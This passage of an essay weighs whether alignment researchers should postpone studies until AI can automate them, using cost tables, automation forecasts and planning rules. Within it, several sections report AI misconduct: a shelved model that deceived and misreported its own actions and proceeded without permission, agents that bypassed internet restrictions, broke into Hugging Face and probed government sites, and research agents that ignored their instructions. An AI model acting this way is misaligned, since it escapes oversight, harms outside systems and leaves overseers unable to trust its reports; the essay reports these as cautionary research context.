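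Carlsmith notes that formal methods cannot establish whether a formal definition captures the intuitive idea behind it, so judging the fit remains conceptual work.

A definition takes far less work than all the studies that could use it. It may fit on a page, and most of the effort goes into finding cases that it handles badly. Researchers could do this faster with better assistants, but they need the definition before agents start the studies. They can find its first faults without running a full study. In the "is" and "are" example, a researcher could think for an afternoon and discover the problem with an explanation that includes everything.

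### Unfinished research as a guide

Even research that people can't finish may help to steer AI. In an online discussion about alignment, one participant argued that current research affects which directions early automated researchers can pursue. People can give an AI system a half-finished research agenda and ask it to continue. Without one, they must rely more on the system's own judgement about what to study. On this view, it makes sense to get as far as possible in the next few years, even on ideas that would take people decades to make practical.

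The argument is meant to hold even if capable AI arrives in two years. Someone who expects AI to finish the work soon would still have a reason to start a long theoretical project now, because the early work would define what the AI has to finish. Another participant added that working out the boundaries of a new research area is among the longest projects, so human contributions would remain useful after AI had automated part of research.

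One objection in the discussion was that some research is meant to change how AI companies build their systems during a critical period, and a safer method that is nearly ready and has some researchers' support is much more useful for this than a few ideas for an AI to develop. The reply was that AI assistance could bring an unfinished idea much closer to readiness. Even a nearly finished method would need AI to do some of the work, because theory and software that could replace today's largest models don't yet exist.

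In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents came up with sensible hypotheses from the research question alone, so an agenda that listed hypotheses might have added little. The agents were much worse at recognising that a test was too small to reject an idea, or that a whole approach had failed. This suggests that a useful agenda would state what evidence is good enough, which apparent successes are misleading, and when to abandon an approach.

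However, agents may not follow such advice. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents rules on how long to explore before choosing an approach, which the agents acknowledged and later ignored. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Until agents follow long-term instructions more reliably, a person has to check that they keep to the agenda.

An agenda can also send a lot of AI labour in the wrong direction. If people misunderstand a problem in 2027, agents may spend 2029 on work based on that mistake. Writing down several competing approaches, with the reasons for doubting each, is safer than presenting one plan as settled. This may take a few weeks for a question researchers already know well, and they have to revise the list when better evidence arrives.

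### A pilot for the interpretability study

Someone who favours waiting can accept all this and still postpone most projects. The first few detectors a researcher builds may teach her a lot about how detectors fail, but the fortieth probably won't. A small experiment can supply the difficult cases a definition needs, and a log of two months' work may contain most of the useful decisions. These benefits justify doing some hands-on work now, chosen for what it teaches, but not every project at full length.

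For the interpretability study, the researcher could run a six-week pilot. She would spend about a month on definitions and judging results, and two weeks on implementation. One model and 300 questions would be enough. She could write the first detector herself, let an assistant write the second, and then question the assistant until she could explain what every part of the code did.

She should also try to fool the detectors. For example, she could begin every question that conflicts with the model's stored information with "As everyone knows". A detector might then score very well by recognising the phrase. If its accuracy collapsed when she removed the phrase, she would have seen for herself how a high score can mislead.

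At the end of the pilot, she would have a draft definition with a list of cases it handles badly, a log of her decisions, and a few dozen questions that she kept offline to test later agents. She would also write down which results should make a future team abandon the definition.

Suppose she then waits two years to do the rest, while coding time halves each year. If the month of conceptual work carries over but she discards the pilot's code, the remaining work will take 3.8 + 1.8 = 5.6 researcher-months.

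| Plan | Work now | Work in two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the whole study now | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Postpone all of it | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Run the pilot, postpone the rest | 1.5 | 5.6 | 7.1 |

The pilot takes half a researcher-month more than postponing everything and nearly five months less than doing the whole study now. If the draft definition turned out useless and she had to start again, the total would be 8.1 months. Writing code by hand could add a week or two.

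She can check whether the pilot has improved her judgement. Before she starts, a colleague gives her ten short detector studies written by agents, with serious flaws planted in half of them, and she marks the ones she would reject. After the pilot, she does the same with ten new studies. Ten studies are too few to detect a small improvement, but if she caught one of the five flawed studies before the pilot and four after it, she would have reason to think she had learned from it. She can later use the same studies to test AI reviewers.

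A team that has built many detectors could skip writing the code by hand and spend two weeks on the definition and the list of difficult cases. A newcomer might need more than six weeks. If her last detectors still fail in ways she didn't expect, she should keep working by hand. Once she can predict most of a detector's failures before running it, she can postpone the work on the other models and the thousands of questions until the coding takes less work.

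## Whether the later AI labour will go to alignment

Even if AI reduces the effort of research as soon as expected, somebody has to use it for the work that alignment researchers have postponed. The companies that own the best models may use them to build better ones instead. AI may also speed up capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, before it speeds up alignment research. Researchers outside these companies may lack access to the models or enough computing power, and the research that AI produces may be unreliable.

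These doubts matter less for one study than for the whole field. After two years of waiting, the interpretability study would need 1.8 months of implementation work, which one interested team with a good coding agent could do. If the whole field postponed most of its engineering, it would need far more AI labour, much of which AI companies would control.

### How companies might divide AI labour

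*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* predicts how companies will use AI researchers from how they use human ones. They already employ many people, and only a small minority work on alignment. If it made sense to put most human-level AI systems on alignment, it would also make sense to put most staff on it today. Competition will probably not ease when one company reaches human-level AI, because the next may be only months behind. The leader can still claim that it can't spare effort for alignment.

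Companies could answer that today's models are far from dangerous and say they will change priorities when that is no longer true. According to the essay, it is hard to believe that companies that are already reckless would do so.

Dickens (2026) estimates in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that capabilities research receives about 100 times as much investment as alignment. The ratio is only a rough guide, because some work serves both purposes and Dickens is an advocate who puts the risk of human extinction on the present path at 25% or more.

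A reader replied that alignment's share may not have to grow. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them on alignment, and AI multiplies its research labour by 100. At the same split, alignment gets the equivalent of 5,000 people. At Dickens's ratio it gets about 1,000, still as many as the company's whole research staff today. Either would be ample for the interpretability study. But capabilities research grows a hundredfold too, so whether alignment keeps pace depends on which field gets harder faster.

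Companies also have a commercial reason to do safety work, because they may be unable to release a model without it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers who train a frontier model with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should have to document the training run's safety before continuing it.

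OpenAI has held back a model on these grounds. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026, but OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release the model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. An alignment method that fixed these faults would have been commercially valuable to OpenAI, which could then have launched the model.

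This incentive is strongest for work that a release depends on. After a model in training gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). So OpenAI used AI labour for safety when its own progress depended on it, but the work was computer security, where success is easy to recognise. No release depends on the interpretability study, unless a company makes detectors of that kind part of its safety review.

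### Which research AI will speed up first

A company that divided AI labour evenly between alignment and capabilities research might still get more from it in capabilities. One online forecast predicts the order in which ten areas of AI research will become ten times faster than today. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI can speed up more easily, and took a weighted average.

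The two factors with the most weight are feedback (how clearly researchers can tell success from failure) and how far labour, rather than computing power, limits progress. The others are the need for insight, the length of tasks, companies' incentives, the available data, and the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine the work. The ratings combine the forecaster's judgement with answers from three chatbots.

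| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software that turns models into agents | 7.35 |
| Control | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Producing and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Supervising highly capable AI | 4.76 | Later stages of training | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Algorithms for initial training | 5.37 |
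| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from feedback. Without that factor, the averages are 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. Leaving out computing power instead widens the gap, to 4.0 for safety and 7.3 for capabilities, because the forecaster expects a shortage of computing power to hold back capabilities research more. METR saw no sign that such a shortage would soon hold Anthropic back, so the true gap may be wider than forecast.

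The forecaster spent about a week on this and stresses how uncertain the ratings and weights are. The scores also don't translate into dates. One reader disputed the ratings for task length, arguing that capabilities researchers have to measure whether a new model is better. The reader argued that once models can do week-long tasks, a straightforward test of them will take very long, while many alignment experiments will still be short.

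Even a two-year lag could be serious. In one of the forecaster's scenarios, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but doesn't greatly speed up alignment research until 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make as much progress as it would in twenty years at today's pace, while alignment research would make perhaps slightly more than two years' worth.

The forecast is less discouraging for a single project, though, because it ranks whole areas of research, and the same coding agents write programs for all of them. An alignment study that is mostly programming should start to need much less human labour at about the same time as similar capabilities work. Conceptual work is most likely to lag.

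### Interruptions and unequal access

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered the use of these models as coding agents. An alignment researcher at OpenAI who had planned to have them run her experiments that week would have had to use weaker models or wait.

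OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, by its own count 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not disclose this publicly until 23 October.

OpenAI had restricted its own researchers before. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, but reviewed the remaining work item by item. It also paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had halted any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government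 sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the September incident. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that a different model caused that incident. Outside researchers who were counting on GPT-6.1 in October didn't get it, though they kept the models they already had.

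An eleven-day delay matters little to someone who has postponed a study for two years. A team that plans to finish in March for a June decision could absorb it, but a team with only a week to spare would miss its deadline. A model that is never released is a bigger problem, because nobody can say how long its replacement will take. These interruptions are a response to what models can do, so they also become more likely as models become more capable.

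Outside researchers can lack the computing power they need even when they have good models. A reader of *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* quoted Anthropic researchers who were looking for the patterns that represent concepts inside one of the company's models. The researchers thought that finding all the patterns with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. AI agents could write the code for such a study almost for free, but a university group still couldn't afford to run it.

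### Labour that people cannot trust

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would also have mattered in research. If an agent sometimes misreports which experiments it ran, people have to check its records, which reduces the saving. Research is hard to judge, so untrustworthy labour can be a net loss, however cheap it is to run.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about automating alignment research, but he concedes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the attempt could plausibly fail. AI labour could then be plentiful but of little use for the most important questions. Postponing work with easily checked results, such as rerunning a known test on new models, carries less of this risk than leaving a theory of honesty to AI.

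### What a delay would buy

A 2023 estimate of how much alignment research AI could do during a temporary pause in capabilities work assumes that a cautious group of developers is some months ahead of its competitors. When its models become too dangerous to improve further, the group stops improving them and puts all its effort into alignment until the others catch up.

The estimate assumes that 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's output achieve as much as one second of a researcher's work, and that the model produces them in ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. At 50 tokens per second in each stream, the AI does five seconds' worth of research every second. It also works 24 hours a day instead of 8, so in one month it does 15 months of research.

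The number of such AI researchers depends on the hardware. If developers trained the model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023, the same chips could later produce about 20 million tokens per second. By this estimate, each month of delay is worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. On the same assumptions, the number should be over 40,000, because the estimate includes the longer working day in the researchers' speed but not in their number. But the figure of 100 tokens is more or less made up, and if the work took 1,000 tokens instead, there would be a tenth as many researchers.

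More chips would add AI researchers but would not make each one faster, so the length of the delay matters most for serial work. The last column below assumes that a person still spends one week of each four-week step checking the work, which reduces the speed-up from 15 times to about 3.3 times.

| Length of the delay | Serial research completed | With a week of human checking per step |
|---|---|---|
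| 11 days | 5.5 months | 5 weeks |
| 1 month | 15 months | 3.3 months |
| 6 months | 7.5 years | 20 months |
| 20 months | 25 years | 5.6 years |

The 25-year pieces of research in Soares's model would need a delay of 20 months if people did not check the work, and seven and a half years if they did. A definition of honest behaviour that takes people a year would need less than a month without checking and under four months with it. However, a group whose models were stolen could lose its whole lead at once.

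Slowing down has some support. Fortune reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models, and CNA notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed his view. But Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's pauses have so far lasted days or weeks, and a 20-month delay is not a safe assumption for planning.

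### Preparing for cheap labour

Alignment researchers can make AI labour more likely to arrive in time and to go to their problems. The online forecast of the order of automation recommends that they build tools for automated safety research now, find out where these tools fail, and make datasets and code easier for agents to use. It also recommends writing detailed project proposals, recording failed experiments, and finding better ways to measure success. Better measures look the most valuable of these, because feedback accounts for nearly all of the gap in the forecast.

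The case for waiting also applies to these preparations. A research tool that takes four months to build in 2026 may take one month in 2028, and the version built in 2026 may not suit the models available by then. It is worth building early if researchers will use it immediately or can plug in new models as they come out. Collecting old drafts and notes can wait even longer, provided nobody deletes them.

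Agreements with AI companies are harder to postpone, because AI doesn't much shorten negotiations and a company will find it easier to promise computing power it doesn't have yet than to give up what it is already using. A company could agree to reserve a fixed share of its computing power for automated safety work, or to let safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. That month could be worth 15 months of serial research, by the 2023 estimate.

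The company may also break its promise. Dickens complains that companies rely on non-binding commitments and often retract them. A commitment is therefore worth more if outsiders can check it, for example if the company publishes quarterly figures on how much computing power its safety teams used. Companies could also agree in advance which safety experiments may continue during a pause, and under what restrictions, so that researchers don't have to wait for a review of each one.

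Preparation for a single study can be modest. Besides giving the pilot's results, the proposal for the interpretability study should estimate the computing required and name a team that intends to do the work. It should also describe a smaller version that the team could run on an older model if the newest one were unavailable. Someone new to the study could then take it over if the first team lost interest.

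### Whether waiting is an argument for faster AI

If alignment researchers rely on later AI labour, companies can use this to justify building more capable AI. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that companies which expect AI to solve alignment are admitting that they can't solve it themselves. They nevertheless treat the plan as sufficient reason to build AI at or beyond human level.

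A researcher who postpones a study until AI can help with it has reason to want AI progress to slow once that help arrives, but not to speed up before then. Suppose AI becomes good enough to help with difficult alignment research in two years, and too dangerous to use without better alignment in four. Researchers then have two years of good help. If all AI progress becomes twice as fast, the help arrives after one year and lasts for only one. If progress doubles in speed only until the help arrives, researchers still get two years of help but lose a year of their own work beforehand. If progress instead keeps its present speed for two years and then slows by half, they get four years of help.

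One version of the plan does require speed. The cautious developers in the 2023 estimate have to stay ahead of their competitors until they stop, so they can't slow down much earlier. But any company can claim to be cautious, and one that doesn't stop when it should will only have brought the danger closer.

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* considers a similar plan for problems that would remain even if people solved alignment, such as AI welfare and gradual loss of human influence. Developers would build human-level AI, then pause and use it to work on those problems. The essay points out that this plan depends on pausing before AI starts to improve itself rapidly, so the best thing to do today is to prepare for the pause. Anyone who intends to leave much of alignment to AI has the same reason to want such preparations.

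Tools for automated safety research could also speed up capabilities research. One commenter thinks this worry is overblown, because AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can and outside tools would add little. If so, general tools would also add little to alignment research, since the companies' own agents will soon be just as good. Outside researchers can do more by making things that companies have less reason to build, such as tests of honesty, collections of deliberately deceptive models, and definitions that agents can work from.

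## Deciding when forecasts of automation disagree

Researchers who leave work for AI to do later need some idea of when it will be able to do it. Automation forecasts differ by years and can change within months. Such disagreement isn't new. In 2017 Toby Ord and some of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each date. As Ord recalls in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, their eight median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, though five of them fell between 2032 and 2035. (A median date is the one by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.)

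### What the forecasters are predicting

One milestone the AI Futures Project forecasts is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

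In August the AI Futures Project described a simple way to calculate when an automated coder will arrive. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, subtracts 1 to get the gain, and assumes that the gain doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup factor of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028.

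Small changes in these guesses move the date a lot. If the gain in programmers' speed doubles every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the automated coder arrives in November 2027. Kokotajlo treats 4% as roughly the lowest plausible gain for August 2026. If the gain was that small and doubles every five months, the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2030.

Two other methods, based on the length of tasks AI can do and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the forecasters supplied the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident and gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

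Five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

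Other forecasters also expected automation sooner, though not all by as much. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely. In another post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads and found nearly full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

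| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

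None of these milestones is an automated alignment researcher. With an automated coder, people would still have to do the interpretability study's 4.8 months of work on definitions and judgement. A superhuman AI researcher would do much more, but a company might prefer a million automated researchers to its human team even if the AI were worse at some parts of the work. Having so many researchers may make up for that weakness in research with clear scores, but probably not in research that requires deciding what honesty means.

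The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that matches top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Those tasks would include alignment research, but the group expects this AI to arrive later than the automated coder.

All the group's forecasts since August assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. OpenAI's pauses have already slowed development below that pace, though only for weeks. Someone planning a project should therefore expect to get the tools somewhat later than the forecast dates.

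### Why the forecasts moved, and why they may move back

A doubling in the pace of progress could be enough to bring a forecast forward by a year or more, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. If the growth of training runs has not sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before. She estimates two to three times as fast.

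Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI has increased only the labour, then labour must have risen four to nine times, the square of two to three. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so they need more labour to keep the same pace. She estimates an increase of about ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but calls her figure very uncertain. If better models then speed up the research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

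In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) gives reasons not to extrapolate from programming to research as a whole. Programming is only one part of AI research, and it takes up less of researchers' time as AI does more of it. Automation of messy tasks that take months could lag behind by many years. He also reports a rule of thumb from METR that when AI succeeds half the time on a set of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Running the agent ten times helps with the middle third, but a project that includes a task from the last third still needs a person.

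Wiblin recorded this in July, before METR's study, and he knows that such judgements go out of date quickly. He had earlier made a video on why experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, and they were changing their minds again by the time he published it.

Ord said earlier in 2026 that he expected progress to slow noticeably from 2027, because AI companies cannot keep increasing computing power so quickly. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down a date. Naam thinks the gap between the forecasts and what agents achieve in real work is growing.

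The forecasts published in November should carry some weight, but less than their number suggests, because they largely depend on one study. A researcher who moved her forecast by a year for each new post would be counting the same evidence several times. Outsiders also cannot check the study's best evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much", and says that even people who worry about extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

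### The chance of being overtaken

The overtaking probability is lower than the chance that AI reaches a milestone, because other conditions must also be met. For example, a researcher might see a 70% chance that automated researchers will exist before anyone needs her result. If they do, she might see an 80% chance that somebody will assign them to her problem and, if so, an 80% chance that their work will be good enough to use. Her overtaking probability is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45%. Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily raise this probability, because people may also need the result sooner.

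The essay by Vaintrob and colleagues proposes postponing questions by default. In a comment on it, Ord agreed that people should leave a topic alone if they knew for certain that it would receive more than 100 times as much work before anyone needed the answers. He then considered a topic with a 50% chance of this and a 50% chance that AI contributes nothing appreciable in time. Work done today is worth less than 1% of what it would otherwise be worth in the first case and keeps its full value in the second, so on average it is worth about half.

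If p is the probability that AI will overtake today's work on a topic, that work keeps about 1 − p of its value, which is half at p = 0.5 and a tenth at p = 0.9. Ord therefore uses p to discount a topic's value and objects to using it to rule topics out. In his experience, the best project of one kind is quite often more than twice as good as the best of another. Someone whose project is that much better than her alternatives should keep working on it even if she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will overtake her.

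A field can divide its effort in the same way. Ord assumes logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of the work on a problem adds the same value. Going from one researcher to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. If n researchers already work on a problem, the value of adding one more is proportional to 1/n.

Suppose a funder divides ten researchers between two equally important problems. AI may overtake the first with probability p but will not overtake the second. If n people work on the first, an extra person there adds (1 − p)/n, compared with 1/(10 − n) on the second. The division is best when these are equal, because the funder then can't gain by moving anyone. That happens when

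n / (10 − n) = 1 − p.

| Overtaking probability for the first problem | Researchers on the first problem | Researchers on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 |

Even at p = 0.9, the funder assigns almost one full-time researcher to the first problem. At p = 0.5, the first problem would get six of the ten researchers if it were three times as important as the second. Ord thinks his calculation supports more work on questions that can wait than Vaintrob and colleagues suggest.

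He considered only two outcomes, no appreciable help from AI or an overwhelming amount, and warned that this may matter. Logarithmic returns also let us value work in the cases in between. If AI brings the total work on a problem to five times what people do, an hour of human work today is worth a fifth as much. Suppose the chances are 50% for overwhelming help, 25% for this moderate amount and 25% for none. Today's work is then worth about 30% of what it would be without AI help, not the 50% we would get by counting moderate help as none. A funder who ignores moderate help will therefore put too many people on the first problem.

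### Planning for a world without the help

Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the essay's authors, accepted Ord's mathematics but doubted that a discount was the right approach. Today's work matters mainly if AI help doesn't come in time, so he suggested planning explicitly for that case. He expected worlds without timely help to go worse than others, but was unsure whether people today could do more good in them. A discount on each topic also leaves out the possibility that people might be able to make timely help more likely.

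Ord agreed that this was technically correct, though he wasn't sure how much difference it would make. A researcher who has already chosen a topic can simply write as if her readers will have no advanced AI to advise them. Choosing between topics on this basis seemed harder to him.

The forecast people plan around could make a real difference to the kind of alignment work they choose. A theory left for automated researchers to complete may be useless if they don't arrive in time. Someone planning for that case would choose a smaller method that people can finish and apply themselves, and would have less reason to prepare datasets for future agents. A funder could support some projects that rely on automated researchers and some that don't, instead of lowering the priority of all work by the same amount.

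The two also disagreed about how high p can reasonably be. Ord thought people should seldom go above 90%. Cotton-Barratt argued that a technological singularity, a period of extremely rapid progress, would bring very many kinds of advances, and that some of the things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others. He thought a probability above 90% could be reasonable once something useful had become very easy, though he did not assume people would do it as soon as they could. As an analogy, he imagined people before the industrial revolution predicting that the world would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon.

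Ord gave three reasons for doubt. People outside AI companies may not have access to the tools. They may need the analysis earlier than expected, because ideas take time to spread. And AI may become very good at engineering before it becomes good at conceptual or philosophical work.

More than 90% seems reasonable for a routine programming task that nobody needs until 2035, but all three of Ord's doubts apply to a definition of honest behaviour that a company needs in 2028. Cotton-Barratt's position is also more moderate than his examples may suggest, since he would commit only part of the total effort to work that assumes help arrives in time.

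Jenner, who had worried that he was doing his interpretability research too early, reached a similar conclusion because he didn't much trust his forecasts of which research AI would take over first. He thought that perhaps the field's mix of projects shouldn't be very different from what it would be if nobody expected automation, although such forecasts should still shift it somewhat.

### The twelve-month study again

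A researcher who postpones the interpretability study and does it herself later needs a different probability, the chance that coding speeds up as much as she expects. If implementation takes a quarter as long in two years, she saves 5.4 months. If she gives that a 60% chance and assumes that otherwise nothing improves, waiting saves 3.2 months on average. She should wait only if having the result two years earlier is worth less than 3.2 months of her own work.

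If coding time only halves in those two years, the saving is 3.6 months, or about 2.2 months on average at the same 60%. The table compares the two cases in researcher-months.

| | Coding takes a quarter as long | Coding takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| Saving if this happens | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Average saving at a 60% chance | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Net gain if lateness costs 2 months | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Net gain if lateness costs 4 months | −0.8 | −1.8 |

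If the loss from waiting is equivalent to two months of her time, waiting is worth it in both cases, though barely in the second. If the loss is equivalent to four months, she should start now in both. In the second case, this holds even if she is certain that coding time will halve, because waiting would then save only 3.6 months. A better estimate of who needs the result, and when, may therefore help her more than a better automation forecast.

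The tools will probably get at least somewhat better in the other 40% of cases, so assuming no improvement understates the value of waiting. But the calculation leaves out what she would learn by doing the study now, and it assumes she has equally useful work for the next two years.

### Waiting in vain and being overtaken

A researcher can go wrong by waiting for AI help that doesn't come in time, or by spending a year on work that AI would soon have done anyway. Suppose the interpretability study has a deadline, and having the result by then is worth V months of her best alternative work. Doing the study herself would take 12 months. If she starts now and AI could have done it in time, she loses 12 months of other work. If she waits and AI can't do it in time, she loses V − 12 months, because she misses the result but gets 12 months of other work done.

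Starting now is therefore better if

(1 − p)·V > 12.

At p = 0.5, the result must be worth more than 24 months of her other work to justify starting now, and at p = 0.9, more than 120 months. If she thinks it is worth 36 months, she would lose twice as much by waiting in vain as by being overtaken, so she should start unless p is above two thirds.

She can reduce the harm from either error. If she starts now and sees after three months that AI is about to overtake her, she can stop, having lost three months instead of twelve, and keep what she has learned. If she waits but finds out early enough that the tools are disappointing, she can still start before the deadline.

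The worst outcome for the field is that everyone makes the same error. If ten teams all wait for AI help that never arrives, nobody has the result, whereas if one team starts and AI overtakes it, the field loses that team's time. Ord recommends a portfolio of work for short, medium and long forecasts, because half the probability lies beyond the median date even if the median is right. He thinks people trying to reduce AI risks currently neglect the longer cases.

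Mowshowitz takes the short forecasts much more seriously, but he still rejects any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they happen later. For an alignment team, this rules out a fixed two-year wait. If automated researchers arrive in 2027, the team may need its result before the wait ends. If they don't, the team needs a reason to start that doesn't depend on their arrival.

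### When to look again

Reviewing a decision to wait can help more than getting the first forecast right. Suppose a researcher loses the equivalent of one month for each year she delays a project. She thinks there is a 60% chance that coding time will halve every year and a 40% chance that it won't fall at all, and she will know which after one year. If she commits to waiting two years, she gains 1.2 months on average. If she reviews after one year and starts at once if coding time hasn't fallen, she gains 1.6 months on average, because she loses only one month in the bad case instead of two. In the good case she waits the second year and still saves 5.4 months of coding, before subtracting two months for the delay.

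She shouldn't count on the forecasts becoming much clearer by then. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project answered that the uncertainty should shrink on average but could easily grow. If the milestone comes to seem further away, the remaining probability spreads over more years.

Public measurements may not help enough either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The researcher could instead keep three coding tasks from her pilot and repeat them with new models every six months. She should time all the human work, including checking, rather than estimate it, because the developers in METR's study thought AI was speeding them up when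 it was slowing them down. Someone else should do the repeats, or she should vary the tasks, so that gains from practice aren't mistaken for gains from better AI.

At each review, she should compare the work time she expects to save by waiting with the harm from another delay. If going a year without the result is as bad as an extra month of work, waiting six more months is as bad as an extra half month. If she has 7.2 months of implementation left, the wait is justified when the next models cut that time by at least 7%. Once implementation has fallen to 1.8 months, they need to cut it by at least 28%.

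She also needs a latest starting date, based on the tools she has tested. Suppose a company will choose its monitoring methods on 1 June 2029. With today's assistants, two people need six months for the study, so they must start by 1 December 2028. If the tests show that the study takes 8.4 researcher-months, they can wait until late January 2029. They should allow an extra month or so in case a company pauses its models, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

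Some news should make her start, or at least reconsider, before the next review:

- A company or government sets an earlier date for a decision that depends on the study.
- Another team can't begin its own timely work without the definition or the dataset.
- Her company restricts the models she was counting on, or their developer shelves them.

If a better-equipped team begins the same study, she should usually drop hers and offer that team her definition and difficult cases. If agents become as good as experienced researchers at choosing and defending definitions, the 4.8 months of conceptual work may shrink too. She should then re-estimate how long the whole study would take before starting it, even if she decided at the last review that she had waited long enough.

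## Career choices under uncertain automation

A team that has postponed the interpretability study can review its decision every six months, but a person has fewer chances to reconsider a career choice. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 commits about five years to it, and if she leaves after two, she has some of the skills but not the degree. She also can't hedge between forecasts the way a funder can by splitting a budget. If she spends half of each week learning theory and the other half lobbying for new laws, she may remain a beginner at both for years.

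### Jurkovic's advice and its changing date

In December 2024 Nikola Jurkovic, who had led workshops on planning for the early arrival of AGI, published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. He defined AGI as a system that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, and his median date for it was then the end of 2027. In his scenario, people still do most of the research at AI companies in 2025 and 2026, and AI agents do most of it from 2027. By the end of 2028, people can no longer contribute to the technical side of that research.

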